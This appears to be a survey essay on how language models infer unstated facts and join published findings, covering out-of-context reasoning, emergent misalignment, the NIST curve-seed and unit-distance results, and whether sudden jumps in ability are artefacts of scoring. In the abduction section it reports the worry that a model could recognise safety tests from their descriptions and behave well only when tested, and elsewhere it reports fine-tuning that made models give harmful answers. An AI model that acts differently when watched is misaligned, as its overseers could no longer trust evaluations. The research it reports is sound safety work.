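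In 2024, a commenter on the post announcing Treutlein and colleagues' results argued that "reasoning" may be the wrong word for what the model does. Before any fine-tuning, a model can already discuss the function x − 176. In the commenter's account, thousands of small updates strengthen the link between the name f and that concept, until f reliably triggers it. If this explanation is right, everything the model then says about f is something it could already say about x − 176.

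One of the researchers replied that models learn to predict the training data much more reliably than they learn to state the rule. In a quick check across models and functions, how well a model predicted outputs for inputs beyond the training range correlated only weakly (about 0.16) with how often it defined the function correctly. If fine-tuning only attached the name f to a concept the model already had, the two should correlate more strongly.

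Under this explanation, the inference still happens, but during training. A model that answers a question about City 50337 may be doing little more than recall, because the training algorithm has already found the one city that fits thousands of noisy distances. It did so by adjusting the weights slightly after each batch of examples until the errors were small for all of them. Evans explicitly allows for reasoning during training. *Out-of-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) supports this view with a different experiment, which taught models new words by training only the lists of numbers that represent those words. The models then applied logical rules, such as transitivity, to the new words more often than chance but not consistently, and most of the reasoning appeared to happen in training.

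The choice of word hardly matters to a developer who has removed a fact from the training data and finds the model using it anyway. The mechanism matters more, because it suggests a limit. Training can attach a code name to Tokyo because the model already has a concept of Tokyo, and it can produce the function x − 176 because the model can assemble that from familiar parts. If the missing item is a long procedure that the model has never come across, it is much less clear what existing knowledge training could build on. Another commenter on the same post thought this limit might not hold, because a model could use one inferred concept as a building block for the next. That is possible, but apart from some simple combinations of functions, the experiments described here tested only a single layer of inference.

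### False inferences from the same mechanism

A model that learns by association will also associate unrelated things. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, fine-tuned five open models with 7 to 9 billion weights on facts about invented people. The models learned where every person lived, but learned the language of only a fifth of them. The researchers then tested whether the models could name the language each of the others spoke.

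When the pairs were real, such as Paris and French, the models almost always ranked the correct language first. The researchers also invented pairs, such as a sport and a kind of music. The models extended these links to new people too, but less reliably. On average, they ranked the music that fit the invented link between 0.17 and 1.28 places below the top of a list of ten candidates, while a random order would put it 4.5 places below. A model could learn a link from as few as four people per pair.

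Huang and colleagues call this hallucination. That is a little harsh, because the invented pairs held without exception in the training data, so the guess followed the evidence. Their mathematical analysis of a very small model helps explain the guess. Training favours the solution with the smallest nuclear norm, a measure of how complex a table of numbers is, and one shared rule is less complex than a separate entry for each person. This preference does not distinguish a real cause from a coincidence, so someone who asked a model for a missing technical detail could get a confident answer based on an accident of the training data.

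### Inferring explanations and traits

In the city task, the model sees the clues in training and later has to name the city they point to. A model might also learn a description in training and later recognise something that fits it. This is a form of abduction, or inferring the most likely explanation of an observation, such as inferring rain from a wet lawn.

In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) tested this with three invented chatbots. Pangolin always replies in German, Albatross gives only wrong yes-or-no answers, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 300 questions and answers that described the chatbots without showing any of their replies. Then they put sample replies in the prompt, as if the model had written them, and asked the model its name.

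After one or more replies in German, GPT-4o called itself Pangolin at least 84 percent of the time. It failed to identify the other two chatbots, and it was less likely to call itself Axolotl after seeing Axolotl's replies than before. One success in three is weak evidence of the ability, especially since GPT-4o called itself Pangolin 49 percent of the time when it had seen no replies. GPT-4o mini showed no evidence of the ability.

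A second experiment gave clearer results for GPT-4o. Imran and colleagues trained it in seven rounds on replies with a growing share of words that begin with vowels. A model that had already learned the descriptions reached about 50 percent after four rounds, while a model that had not learned them took all seven. GPT-4o mini again showed no difference. GPT-4o called itself Axolotl more often at first, but by the sixth round it did so less often than at the start, perhaps because it was forgetting the descriptions.

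These results don't show whether the model takes two steps, first recognising that the chatbot answers in German and then identifying it as Pangolin, or simply associates German text with the name. Imran and colleagues point out that only a model that takes both steps should be able to work out which chatbot did not write the replies. The question interests them because training data can also describe how developers test models for safety. A model that recognises situations from their descriptions might recognise such a test and behave well only during the test.

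Models also infer traits and personas from narrow training data. Evans gives the example of a model that learned to make risky financial choices from data that never mentioned risk, and then described itself as "risk-loving". In the best-known case, recounted in Nadaf's *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, on 20 percent of tries with eight selected questions and 6 percent with a broader set of 48. (This is called emergent misalignment, where "emergent" means that nobody trained the model for it, whatever the model's size.) The effect largely disappeared when researchers presented the same code as material for a security course, which suggests that the model had inferred something about the kind of person who would write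 it. Nadaf found that a model with 14 billion weights internally distinguished reckless from cautious speakers before any such training. Blocking that representation during fine-tuning cut the harmful answers from 27.7 percent to zero, but also kept the model from learning the narrow behaviour. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues, 2026) found that the rate of unsafe answers on the subject of training predicts the rate on other subjects, in roughly the same way across five models. Training can still have unexpected effects. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026), Terry expected a model trained to like teams from the American South to become more conservative and one trained to like coastal teams to become more liberal. Both models' political answers changed, but mostly in the same ways. Terry leaves the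 cause open, and suggests that the models may have become less coherent or simply learned to express opinions.

### How far this is from a dangerous procedure

These experiments hide little information. The parity task hides eight yes-or-no values, the mixture task one of ten possible pairs, and the city task one well-known place. A laboratory procedure has many steps and quantities, and one mistake can ruin the result. Suppose ten details were missing and a model inferred each one correctly 56 percent of the time, the rate at which GPT-3.5 named the cities. If the errors were independent, it would get all ten right about 0.3 percent of the time. Better models would raise that figure, and some details would be easier than others, but the difficulty grows quickly with the number of gaps.

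The models also had a great deal of clean evidence, with about 5,000 examples for each city and 32,000 for the eight parity variables. Treutlein and colleagues didn't test how few would be enough. Four examples were enough for Huang and colleagues, but each one stated the link between two things outright, so the comparison isn't fair. For an obscure technical detail, the whole public record may contain only a few indirect hints.

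Treutlein and colleagues fine-tuned models on collections in which every document related to a hidden value. In pretraining, the relevant documents are scattered among trillions of tokens about other things. The researchers think this could make the inference harder, but that the greater variety of pretraining data could also help.

Some evidence comes from pretraining, but it concerns grammar. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which models learned a grammatical pattern even though all direct examples of it had been removed from the training data. The study then searched the remaining text for the sentences that had most influenced the model, and treated the top 60,000 as the indirect evidence for each pattern. A developer who removed a dangerous fact from training data would face a similar situation. But grammar is an easy case, since nearly every sentence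 in a language provides some evidence about it.

In 2024, Treutlein and colleagues thought it unlikely that models could yet infer unstated facts in a way that mattered for safety, because the tasks they tested were simple and the results were brittle. They expected the ability to improve with larger models, and thought it possible, though unlikely, that some real dangers would have the same structure as their tasks. The closest match would be a single missing value in an otherwise well-documented subject, where the model already has the relevant concepts and many documents limit what the value can be. Deleting only the sentences that state the value would then give little protection. Inferring a whole procedure from scattered hints, without writing out any reasoning, is far beyond anything these experiments show. But a person looking for the missing steps doesn't need the model to work that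 way, because it can also write out its reasoning and search for what it doesn't know.

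## Joining published findings through written reasoning and search

Once a model has written down the bridge entity, it can read that name like any other word in the question and start the second lookup from the first layer. The order in which the layers store the facts then no longer matters, and the model can follow chains with far more hops than a single pass allows. The models that Balesni and colleagues tested could combine invented facts they had learned separately only when they could write out the intermediate step.

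A model with a search tool can use facts it didn't learn in training. It writes a query, a program adds the results to its context, and the model reads them before deciding what to look up next. It can use documents that appeared after its training, or ones the developer removed from the training data, as long as they are still online.

Long chains of reasoning can still fail because errors accumulate. If a model gets each step right 99 percent of the time and the errors are independent, it completes 100 steps without a mistake only 37 percent of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). But a person, or the model itself, can check a written step and redo it. Choosing which facts to join is often harder than getting the steps right, because a thousand findings make 499,500 pairs and nearly all of them yield nothing useful.

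### Finding the right premises among others

A small model that has to answer at once can fail when the prompt includes even a few irrelevant facts. In *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) asked models questions that required combining two facts from the prompt, and allowed no written steps. A typical prompt stated that a species belongs to a genus and that the genus belongs to a family, all with made-up names, and asked for the species' family. Llama 2 7B, a Meta model from 2023, could answer this. When the researchers added a second chain about another species, the probability the model gave to the right family fell by half, as one would expect if it were picking between the two families at random. Two newer models of similar size also failed.

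Guo and colleagues trained a three-layer model from scratch on prompts that each contained five chains of symbols. They reshuffled the symbols for every prompt, so the model could not memorise any links. By about step 400 of training, it had learned to guess, giving roughly equal probability to the last symbol of each chain. After about step 800, its accuracy jumped to nearly 100 percent.

The guessing model could tell a final item from a bridge entity without following any chain. A bridge entity appears twice in the prompt, at the end of one premise and the start of another, and the two appearances cancelled out in the model's calculation. Final items appear only once, so they remained candidates.

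After the jump, the model followed the chain that the question was about. Its first layer labeled each item with the item before it in the same premise. The second layer found the bridge entity labeled with the question's item and copied that entity. The third layer used the copied entity to find the final item in the same way. Each further hop would take another layer, so depth still limits the number of hops when the facts are in the prompt, unless the model writes down the bridge entity.

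Guo and colleagues explained the jump with a much simpler system that has only three adjustable numbers. Let α be the strength of the labelling step, β that of the first lookup and γ that of the second. Then

w₁ = s(α),  w₂ = s(β w₁),  w₃ = s(γ w₁ w₂)

Here s is an S-shaped curve that starts near zero (its exact form differs slightly between the steps), and the loss falls as w₃ rises. Because γ is multiplied by w₁ and w₂, strengthening the second lookup does almost nothing while the earlier steps are weak. The earlier steps also help little without the second lookup. In a simulation, the loss stayed flat for about 1,000 steps, then dropped as all three numbers rose together. This jump came as one small model was trained for longer, so it is not an emergent ability in the 2022 sense, which concerns larger models.

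Llama 2 7B learned to overcome the distraction after fine-tuning on only 1,000 prompts with two chains each, and it also did well on prompts with five. Guo and colleagues had predicted this because they thought the large model would learn the same procedure as the small one. The result supports their theory, but a different procedure could also have worked on the longer prompts. Their prompts also always gave the first premise of a chain before the second, whereas published findings come in no such order, and often nobody has asked the question that would connect them.

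### Undiscovered public knowledge

In 1986, Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, described what he called "undiscovered public knowledge". Suppose one group of researchers publishes a link between A and B, and another publishes a link between B and C. If the two groups don't read or cite each other, a link between A and C may follow from the published record without anyone having noticed it.

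Swanson's best-known example concerns Raynaud's syndrome, in which small blood vessels narrow too much in response to cold or stress, leaving fingers and toes pale and numb. Medical papers described several features of patients' blood and blood vessels. Separate papers, mostly about diet and heart disease, described the effects of fish oil.

| B, the shared factor | Studies of Raynaud's syndrome | Studies of fish oil |
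|---|---|---|
| thickness of the blood | often raised | lowers it |
| clumping of platelets | often increased | reduces it |
| narrowing of blood vessels | excessive | reduces it |

Swanson found no paper that connected fish oil with Raynaud's, and proposed that the oil might help people with the condition. In 1989 DiGiacomo, Kremer and Shah published a double-blind trial with 32 patients. Fish oil delayed the onset of symptoms in the cold for patients whose Raynaud's had no underlying disease, but not for those whose Raynaud's was caused by another disease.

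The fish oil case resembles a two-hop question with B as the bridge entity, but the inference is weaker. The answer to the song question follows once we know that Lennon performed the song and Ono was his spouse. But fish oil may not help people with Raynaud's even if it thins the blood and their blood is thick, because the thick blood could be a side effect of the disease, or the thinning could be too small to matter. Joining the papers therefore produced a hypothesis that only the trial could test.

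Someone starting from the disease also has many possible chains to consider. If 100 bodily factors are linked to the disease and 100 substances affect each factor, there are 10,000 chains. Swanson and Neil Smalheiser later built Arrowsmith, software that listed the terms shared by two sets of papers and left a person to judge which ones mattered. A language model can do part of this judging because it can identify from the text whether a substance raises or lowers a factor.

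### Predicting results the model has not read

Today's models have probably read about Swanson's fish oil discovery many times, so it is useless as a test of them. A fair test needs findings that were not in the training data. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, Luo and colleagues (2024) took abstracts from 2023 issues of the *Journal of Neuroscience* and wrote a second version of each, changing the result but keeping the background and methods. They then asked models and human neuroscientists to pick the real version.

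The models averaged 81.4 percent correct, compared with 63.4 percent for 171 human experts and 50 percent for guessing. The abstracts could have been online before publication, so the researchers also checked whether the models had memorised them. When a model has memorised a text, it predicts that text much better than would be expected from how far an ordinary compression program can shrink it. The researchers found no sign of this with the abstracts.

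The models did much worse when they saw only the sentences that differed between the two versions. This suggests that they used the background and methods to judge which result was likely, and didn't just detect awkward wording in the altered text. To do this, they had to draw on patterns in earlier research.

However, choosing between two results is much easier than thinking of a connection nobody has made. Luo and colleagues measured which version each model assigned a higher probability, without having it search or write out any reasoning. The models they tested are also now several generations old. Two results from 2026 show what newer models can do when they have to produce the answer themselves.

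### Where the curve seeds came from

Many websites prove their identity with digital signatures based on elliptic curves, equations containing a few fixed numbers. The US standards agency NIST adopted a set of these curves in 2000. For each curve discussed here, it published a 20-byte number called a seed. A hash function, which scrambles its input unpredictably, turns the seed into a value that fixes one of the curve's coefficients. The designer therefore couldn't choose the coefficient directly, but could have tried seeds until one produced a curve with a secret weakness. The National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied the seeds without explaining where they came from, as Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) recounts.

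The best clue came from Jerry Solinas, an NSA employee, who recalled that the seeds were hashes of a joke like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". He no longer remembered the exact words, and he died in 2023. That year the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda offered a bounty for the answer. People who tried to find the phrase, including Anthropic employees, failed.

Then an Anthropic employee asked an internal Claude model how the seeds had been made and gave it no hints. The model found the answer in less than half an hour, according to Infobae's *Un modelo de Claude resolvió en 30 minutos un misterio* (2026). Claude set the joke aside and guessed that the original program had used one of the random number generators common in the 1990s. It wrote a program to compare the seeds with 34 combinations of such generators. In some seeds, the first bit of every 32-bit block was zero, which would happen by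 chance once in 5,810 cases. That pattern fits lrand48, a generator supplied with the C programming language. Owen (2026), in *What the solved NIST P-256 seed mystery means*, explains that lrand48 outputs only the top 31 bits of a 48-bit internal state, so the first bit of a 32-bit block is zero.

The generator computes each state from the one before it by a fixed rule:

xₖ₊₁ = (a xₖ + c) mod 2⁴⁸

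The constants a and c are public, so anyone who knows one state can calculate all the later ones. Because a is odd, the rule also works in reverse. The seeds of the main curves contain only a few bits from each state, but 20 bytes give 160 bits of evidence about a 48-bit number. Claude recovered the state with the Lenstra–Lenstra–Lovász algorithm, a standard method for problems of this kind, and then ran the generator backwards to its starting point.

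A starting state has the starting value in its upper 32 bits and a fixed pattern in its lower 16. One state in 65,536 has this pattern by chance. The seed of P-256, one of the most widely used curves, was the 1,842nd candidate in its run, about 37,000 steps from the start, so a false match was quite possible. But the starting values turned out to be clock readings from the right period. All ten seeds for this family of curves, five from NIST's standard and five from a related one, came from six readings between May 1997 and April 1998, which coincidence can't plausibly explain.

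Valsorda (2026) confirmed the result in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* by writing a separate program that regenerates the seeds from the clock readings. The original method was very simple. The program started the generator from the current time, took 20 bytes at a time as a candidate seed, and rejected any that gave an unsuitable curve.

Everything needed for the solution was public. NIST had published the seeds, the generator's rule is in programming manuals, and programmers commonly start such generators from the clock. Someone who guessed which generator was used, and that it was started from the clock, could even have skipped the lattice method and tried every second of 1997. At 37,000 steps for each second, that takes about 1.2 trillion steps, which an ordinary computer can complete in hours. People seem to have missed the solution mainly because a mistaken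 story led them to look in the wrong place.

Some details remain unexplained. Valsorda's list shows 21 valid candidates in the six runs, but NIST and the other standard's authors published only ten. Nobody knows why the program skipped the rest. This leaves some room for deliberate choice, but far too little for the attack that critics had worried about. Valsorda calculates that the NSA would have had barely 30 bits of freedom in choosing clock readings and candidates, while the attack needed about 70. Claude also failed to explain one seed from another family of curves. The clock readings recovered for four other seeds in that family pointed to February 1984 and fit only when doubled, which gives 17 April 1998. Anthropic suggests that the program may have halved the time, which is plausible but less certain than the other findings.

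### The unit distance conjecture

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart in a row give n − 1 pairs. A large square grid with the same spacing gives about 2n, because each point inside it has four nearest neighbours and each pair involves two points.

A grid can have more pairs of points at the same distance if that distance is not the shortest one. Points that differ by 1 across and 8 up are √65 apart, since 1² + 8² = 65, and so are points that differ by 4 and 7, since 4² + 7² = 65. Counting both orders and all directions, each point deep inside the grid has 16 neighbours at this distance, which gives about 8n pairs for n points. Shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 makes that distance one unit.

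Erdős used numbers with more and more such representations as n grows. One way to find them is to treat the grid points as Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. The number 65 then factorises into (2 + i)(2 − i)(3 + 2i)(3 − 2i), and grouping the factors differently gives the different neighbours. For example, (2 + i)(3 + 2i) is 4 + 7i, while (2 + i)(3 − 2i) is 8 − i. With suitable choices, this method gives n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs for some constant C. The exponent falls slowly towards 1 as n grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could give essentially more pairs.

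In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture by showing that, for infinitely many values of n, some arrangement has at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. The model's proof gave no value for δ, but the mathematician Will Sawin showed that 0.014 works. The gain is small, since n has to grow by a factor of about 3 × 10²¹ before n^0.014 doubles, but this extra exponent doesn't shrink towards zero as the one in Erdős's construction does.

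According to OpenAI's announcement (2026), the model started from Erdős's construction and replaced the Gaussian integers with more complicated number systems, called algebraic number fields, whose richer symmetries produce many more differences of length one. To show that suitable fields exist, it used infinite class field towers, which are endless sequences of number fields, each built on the last in a tightly controlled way, and Golod–Shafarevich theory, which can show that such a sequence never ends. Number theorists already knew these tools well but were surprised that the tools were relevant to distances in the plane.

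This is close to Swanson's pattern. Erdős had linked distances in the plane to a simple number field, and number theorists had linked number fields to infinite towers, but apparently nobody had combined the two links. The model had to find this connection and also build an argument that held at every step.

People chose the problem and checked the answer. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, reports that Lijie Chen used the model and that Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney verified the proof, which has no human co-authors. Outside mathematicians then also checked it and wrote a companion paper. OpenAI says it used a general-purpose model, not one trained specifically for mathematics, and gave it this problem as part of a collection of Erdős's problems. The success therefore doesn't show how often the model solves such problems.

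### Recombination or a new idea?

Mathematicians have described the unit distance proof in different ways. The number theorist Arul Shankar, whom OpenAI quotes, sees it as evidence that models can have original ideas and carry them out. Thomas Bloom, writing in the companion paper, expects AI to solve more problems by finding unexpected connections and pushing existing methods to their limit. Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026) reports that Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto called the proof the first result produced autonomously by an AI that was exciting in itself. These judgements can all be right, because an unexpected connection can be an original idea even if everything it connects was already known.

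When judging what a model could do with public knowledge, it helps to separate recombination from new ideas. In recombination, every fact and method is already in the literature and only the link between them is new. A new idea, in the stricter sense, adds a concept or method that the literature lacks. The fish oil hypothesis is recombination, and so is Claude's explanation of the seeds, even though reaching it required a good guess.

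The unit distance proof is harder to classify, because the answer depends on how finely one divides the proof into steps. In broad terms, the model swapped one number field for others and applied known theorems. But to do this it had to work out which fields would serve and how to turn them into points in a plane, which no earlier paper had done. Dividing the proof more finely doesn't settle the question, because almost any proof, including a brilliant one by a human, can be broken into steps that each follow a familiar rule.

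OpenAI has published only an abridged version of the model's written reasoning. A full record might show whether the model tried many tools until one worked or saw early on why class field towers would fit. Even that record could miss ideas that the model recalled or combined inside its layers without writing them down. It is very unlikely that someone had already published the solution, since there had been little progress in eighty years and the experts were surprised. But a paper or online discussion in the training data could have suggested that other number fields might be worth trying, and outsiders can't search OpenAI's data to check.

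A more direct test would be to train a model on text with every mention of class field towers removed, deny it search, and see whether it invents them or reaches the same result another way. The answer matters for safety as well as mathematics, because removing an essential piece of knowledge should stop a model that can only recombine what is known, provided it can't look that piece up. A model that can invent a substitute would be much harder to stop. We can't tell from the unit distance proof or the elliptic-curve result which kind of model produced them, because the necessary tools were already public in both cases.

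## Are sudden jumps in ability real or produced by the measure?

Tests on small models can give developers early warning of a dangerous ability to combine public knowledge if that ability grows steadily with model size, but not if it is absent up to some size and then appears. In 2022 many abilities of language models seemed to appear suddenly, and researchers have argued since then about whether the jumps came from the models or from the scoring.

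### The claim of 2022

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected published results for several families of models and plotted the scores against the computing power used in training, which mostly rises with the number of weights. On many tasks, models scored near chance over a wide range of sizes and then, beyond some size, far above it. Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and added that nobody could predict such an ability by extending the trend from small models. They listed 137 such abilities, according to *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025), a survey of later research.

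Most of the tasks used few-shot prompting, in which the prompt contains a few solved examples followed by a new question. Others tested a technique, such as chain of thought, which counted as emergent if it helped only large models. The table gives some of the cases. (LaMDA and PaLM were Google models.)

| Ability | Model | Weights when it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion |
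| the same with four or five digits | GPT-3 | 175 billion |
| exam questions in 57 subjects (the MMLU benchmark) | GPT-3 | 175 billion |
| telling whether a word means the same in two sentences | PaLM | 540 billion |
| gaining from a chain of thought on mathematical word problems | LaMDA | 68 billion |
| gaining from written steps when adding eight-digit numbers, after fine-tuning | LaMDA | 40 million |

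These sizes depend on the model as well as the task. A version of PaLM with 62 billion weights scored above chance on 14 tasks where LaMDA with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion did not, perhaps because its training data were better.

People also misread flat curves. GPT-3 scored at chance on the word-meaning task even at its largest size, and its developers suspected the model's design or training objective was at fault. PaLM had essentially the same design and succeeded with more computing power.

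### How smooth progress can look like a jump

Wei and colleagues had already noticed that the scoring might partly explain the jumps. On six tasks where small models scored near chance, the loss on the correct answers still fell as the models grew. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, developed this observation into a testable theory.

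Suppose the correct answer to a question has L tokens, and a model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. An exact-match score gives credit only if every token is right, which happens with probability p^L. The average number of wrong tokens is L(1 − p). For a ten-token answer, as p rises from 0 to 1, the average number of wrong tokens falls in a straight line, while the chance of an exact match stays near zero at first and then climbs steeply.

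| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of a fully correct answer | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 0.11 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

Going from 0.5 to 0.8 removes three of the five errors but raises the exact-match score only to 11 percent. The score then rises to 60 percent between 0.8 and 0.95, though this step removes only another one and a half errors.

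To bring in the size of the model, Schaeffer and colleagues assumed that the loss per token falls as a power of the number of weights N:

ℓ(N) = (N/c)^α, with α below zero

If the loss ℓ is measured in bits, the chance p of getting a token right is 2^(−ℓ), so the chance of getting all L tokens of an answer right is 2^(−Lℓ). Suppose that α is about −0.3, so that a model ten times larger has half the loss, and that the smallest model has a loss of 1 bit per token. Over four tenfold increases in size, exact match on ten-token answers rises from 0.1 percent to 3, 18, 42 and 65 percent, although nothing special happens inside the model at any of these sizes.

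In practice, short tests and a shortage of large models make the climb look steeper. A model that is right 0.1 percent of the time will most likely score zero on a test with 100 questions, so its slight ability goes unnoticed. GPT-3 was available with 6.7 billion weights and with 175 billion but nothing in between, and a steep climb over that 26-fold gap looks like a sudden jump.

The assumption of independence is false, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge. A model that fails to carry a digit may get several digits wrong at once. In the extreme case, where the digits are either all right or all wrong, exact-match accuracy at p = 0.9 would be 90 percent instead of 35, and it would rise no more sharply than p.

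Multiple-choice questions need a different explanation, because the answer may be a single letter. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the general pattern, in which a hidden score rises smoothly with scale but the test records only whether it exceeds some threshold. The model's answer to a question changes from wrong to right when the correct option scores higher than every other option. This explains a sudden jump on one question. But if thousands of questions changed at different model sizes, their average would rise gradually, so a jump in the average requires many of them to change at about the same size.

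### Three tests of the explanation

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested four sizes of GPT-3, from 350 million to 175 billion weights, on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. When the answer had four or five digits, the exact-match score jumped as model size increased. They then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to reach the correct answer, and found gradual improvement. With more test questions, they found that even the smallest models were right more often than chance. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as p^L predicts.

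Berti and colleagues dispute how smooth these results are. Some of the rescored curves are uneven, and the plot with the extra questions has a logarithmic axis, which makes a rise from under 10 percent to nearly 100 look gentle. It is also hard to tell a smooth curve from a jump with only four models.

For the second test, Schaeffer and colleagues looked for patterns in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. If jumps belong to particular abilities, they should appear under every reasonable measure. They gave each combination of task, measure and model family an emergence score, roughly the total rise in performance divided by the typical change from one model size to the next. Possible jumps appeared under at most 5 of 39 measures. Of the cases Wei had marked by hand as jumps, more than 92 percent appeared under exact match or multiple-choice grade, which is 1 if the model gives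 the correct option the highest probability and 0 otherwise.

Berti and colleagues object that the analysis required an emergence score above 100. Four models scoring 5, 10, 20 and 90 percent would get only 8.5, although most people would call the rise from 20 to 90 a jump. The 92 percent is also hard to interpret without knowing how often BIG-Bench uses the two measures. If it uses them for most tasks, most jumps will appear under those measures whatever the cause.

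A follow-up by Schaeffer and colleagues avoids this problem by rescoring the same models on the same tasks. They took tasks on which LaMDA's performance seemed to jump when measured by multiple-choice grade. The jumps disappeared when they used the Brier score instead, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities a model gives to the options.

Some of the reported jumps may also be due to chance. About 220 tasks, 40 measures and 10 model families give up to 88,000 combinations, and random variation alone would probably produce a jump in a few of them.

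For the third test, Schaeffer and colleagues created jumps on purpose. They trained small networks of different sizes to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they counted a photograph as reconstructed only if its error was below a fixed cutoff, the larger networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly. Networks that recognised handwritten characters showed a similar jump when they had to get several characters in a row right. These experiments show that a measure can create a jump, but not that it created all the well-known ones. Schaeffer and colleagues claim only that some reported abilities are mirages, and they say explicitly that language models may have emergent abilities.

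### When only a complete answer is useful

Exact match is often the measure users care about. Berti and colleagues give the sum 4237 + 5487 = 9724. A model that answers 2724 is only one edit away from the correct answer, but it is wrong by 7,000. A password with one wrong character does not work, and a long procedure can fail because of one bad step. For tasks like these, the chance of a usable result really does rise steeply, even though errors per token decline gradually.

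When a person can repair an answer that is nearly right, the number of errors matters more than whether there are any. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best measure depends on what people want. They knew of no study on whether human judgements of quality themselves have thresholds.

Performance on a few tasks seems to jump even under measures that give partial credit. Berti and colleagues mention French-to-English translation scored with BLEU, which counts how many runs of words a translation shares with a reference version. This is a weak counterexample. BLEU multiplies the results for runs of one, two, three and four words, so a translation that shares no run of four words with the reference scores zero, even if it shares many single words. Schaeffer and colleagues showed in simulations that BLEU, too, can turn a small change in the error rate into a large change in score.

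### A smooth score may not predict the jump

If a smooth score lies behind every jump, researchers should be able to predict when accuracy will rise by measuring that score in small models and extending the curve. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) examined why this often fails. They studied five families of models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks and measured, for each question, how closely the score followed the computing power used in training.

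They started with the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the correct answer, out of everything it could write. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, this measure had a correlation above 0.75 with computing power for about 90 percent of the questions. They then divided the probability of the correct option by the total for all the listed options, as a multiple-choice test in effect does. The correlation stayed above 0.75 for only about 40 percent of the questions, and converting the results into right or wrong answers lowered the correlations further.

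Multiple-choice results are hard to predict because they also depend on how much probability the model gives the wrong options. Suppose a model gives the correct one of four options a probability of 0.4. It answers correctly if the other three get 0.2 each, but incorrectly if one of them gets 0.6, so predicting the 0.4 perfectly is not enough to predict the result. Larger models tend to give more probability to both the correct option and the wrong ones, by amounts that vary enormously from question to question, and these variations do not cancel out in the average.

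The Brier score didn't solve the problem, because it also depends on the probabilities a model gives the wrong options. It can make a jump disappear from a plot and still predict poorly what a larger model will get right. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest also forecasting the probability of every wrong option, but they leave open whether anyone can do that accurately.

### Thresholds that survive a continuous measure

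In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) compared models by their pretraining loss instead of their size. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion weights on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and tested them on 12 benchmarks about every 43 billion tokens. Models with the same loss got about the same scores whatever their size, so a small model trained on more text could match a larger one trained on less.

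On eight of the benchmarks, scores improved from the start. The other four were two sets of exam questions, MMLU and the Chinese C-Eval, and a set of mathematical word problems in English and Chinese. On these, every model stayed at chance until its loss fell to about 2.2 (3.2 in the bits used earlier), and then began to improve. Du and colleagues wrote this as

score = f(L) if L < η, and 0 otherwise

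where L is the pretraining loss, η is the threshold, 0 stands for chance, and f rises as the loss falls. They proposed calling an ability emergent if it is absent at higher losses and present at lower ones. This is compatible with the 2022 definition, since a larger model trained on the same amount of text usually has a lower loss.

Du and colleagues checked whether the threshold on the two sets of exam questions came from the scoring. The probability of the correct option, a continuous measure, stayed flat and then rose at the same point. The Brier score improved earlier, but they argue that this improvement didn't come from learning to answer the questions. A model that gives each of four options 25 percent has a Brier score of 0.75 (lower is better), and no model above the threshold did better than that. A model that puts all its probability on a randomly chosen option would average 1.5,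 so it could halve its score by spreading its probability evenly. Some of the smooth improvement that Schaeffer and colleagues found in LaMDA may have the same cause.

Scores climb gradually once the loss is below the threshold, so the curve bends rather than jumps. Simple forecasting still fails, because nothing in the flat part of the curve shows where the bend will come.

It also seems to conflict with the *Olmo 3* report, where the probability of correct answers rose in models that still scored at chance. Both observations can be true, because the correct and incorrect options can become more probable together without the model getting better at choosing between them.

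The figure of 2.2 depends on the text and on how the developer splits it into tokens, as Du and colleagues point out. Models with the same loss can also have different abilities if their training data differ. Berti and colleagues describe experiments by Elhady and others, who continued training a 7-billion-weight Llama 2 on Basque text, either alone or mixed with 20 percent English. The two versions predicted Basque almost equally well. On Basque multiple-choice tests, however, the version with English gained eight points within 2,000 training steps, while the Basque-only version never made a similar gain. The Basque-only version had largely lost the ability to learn from examples in the prompt.

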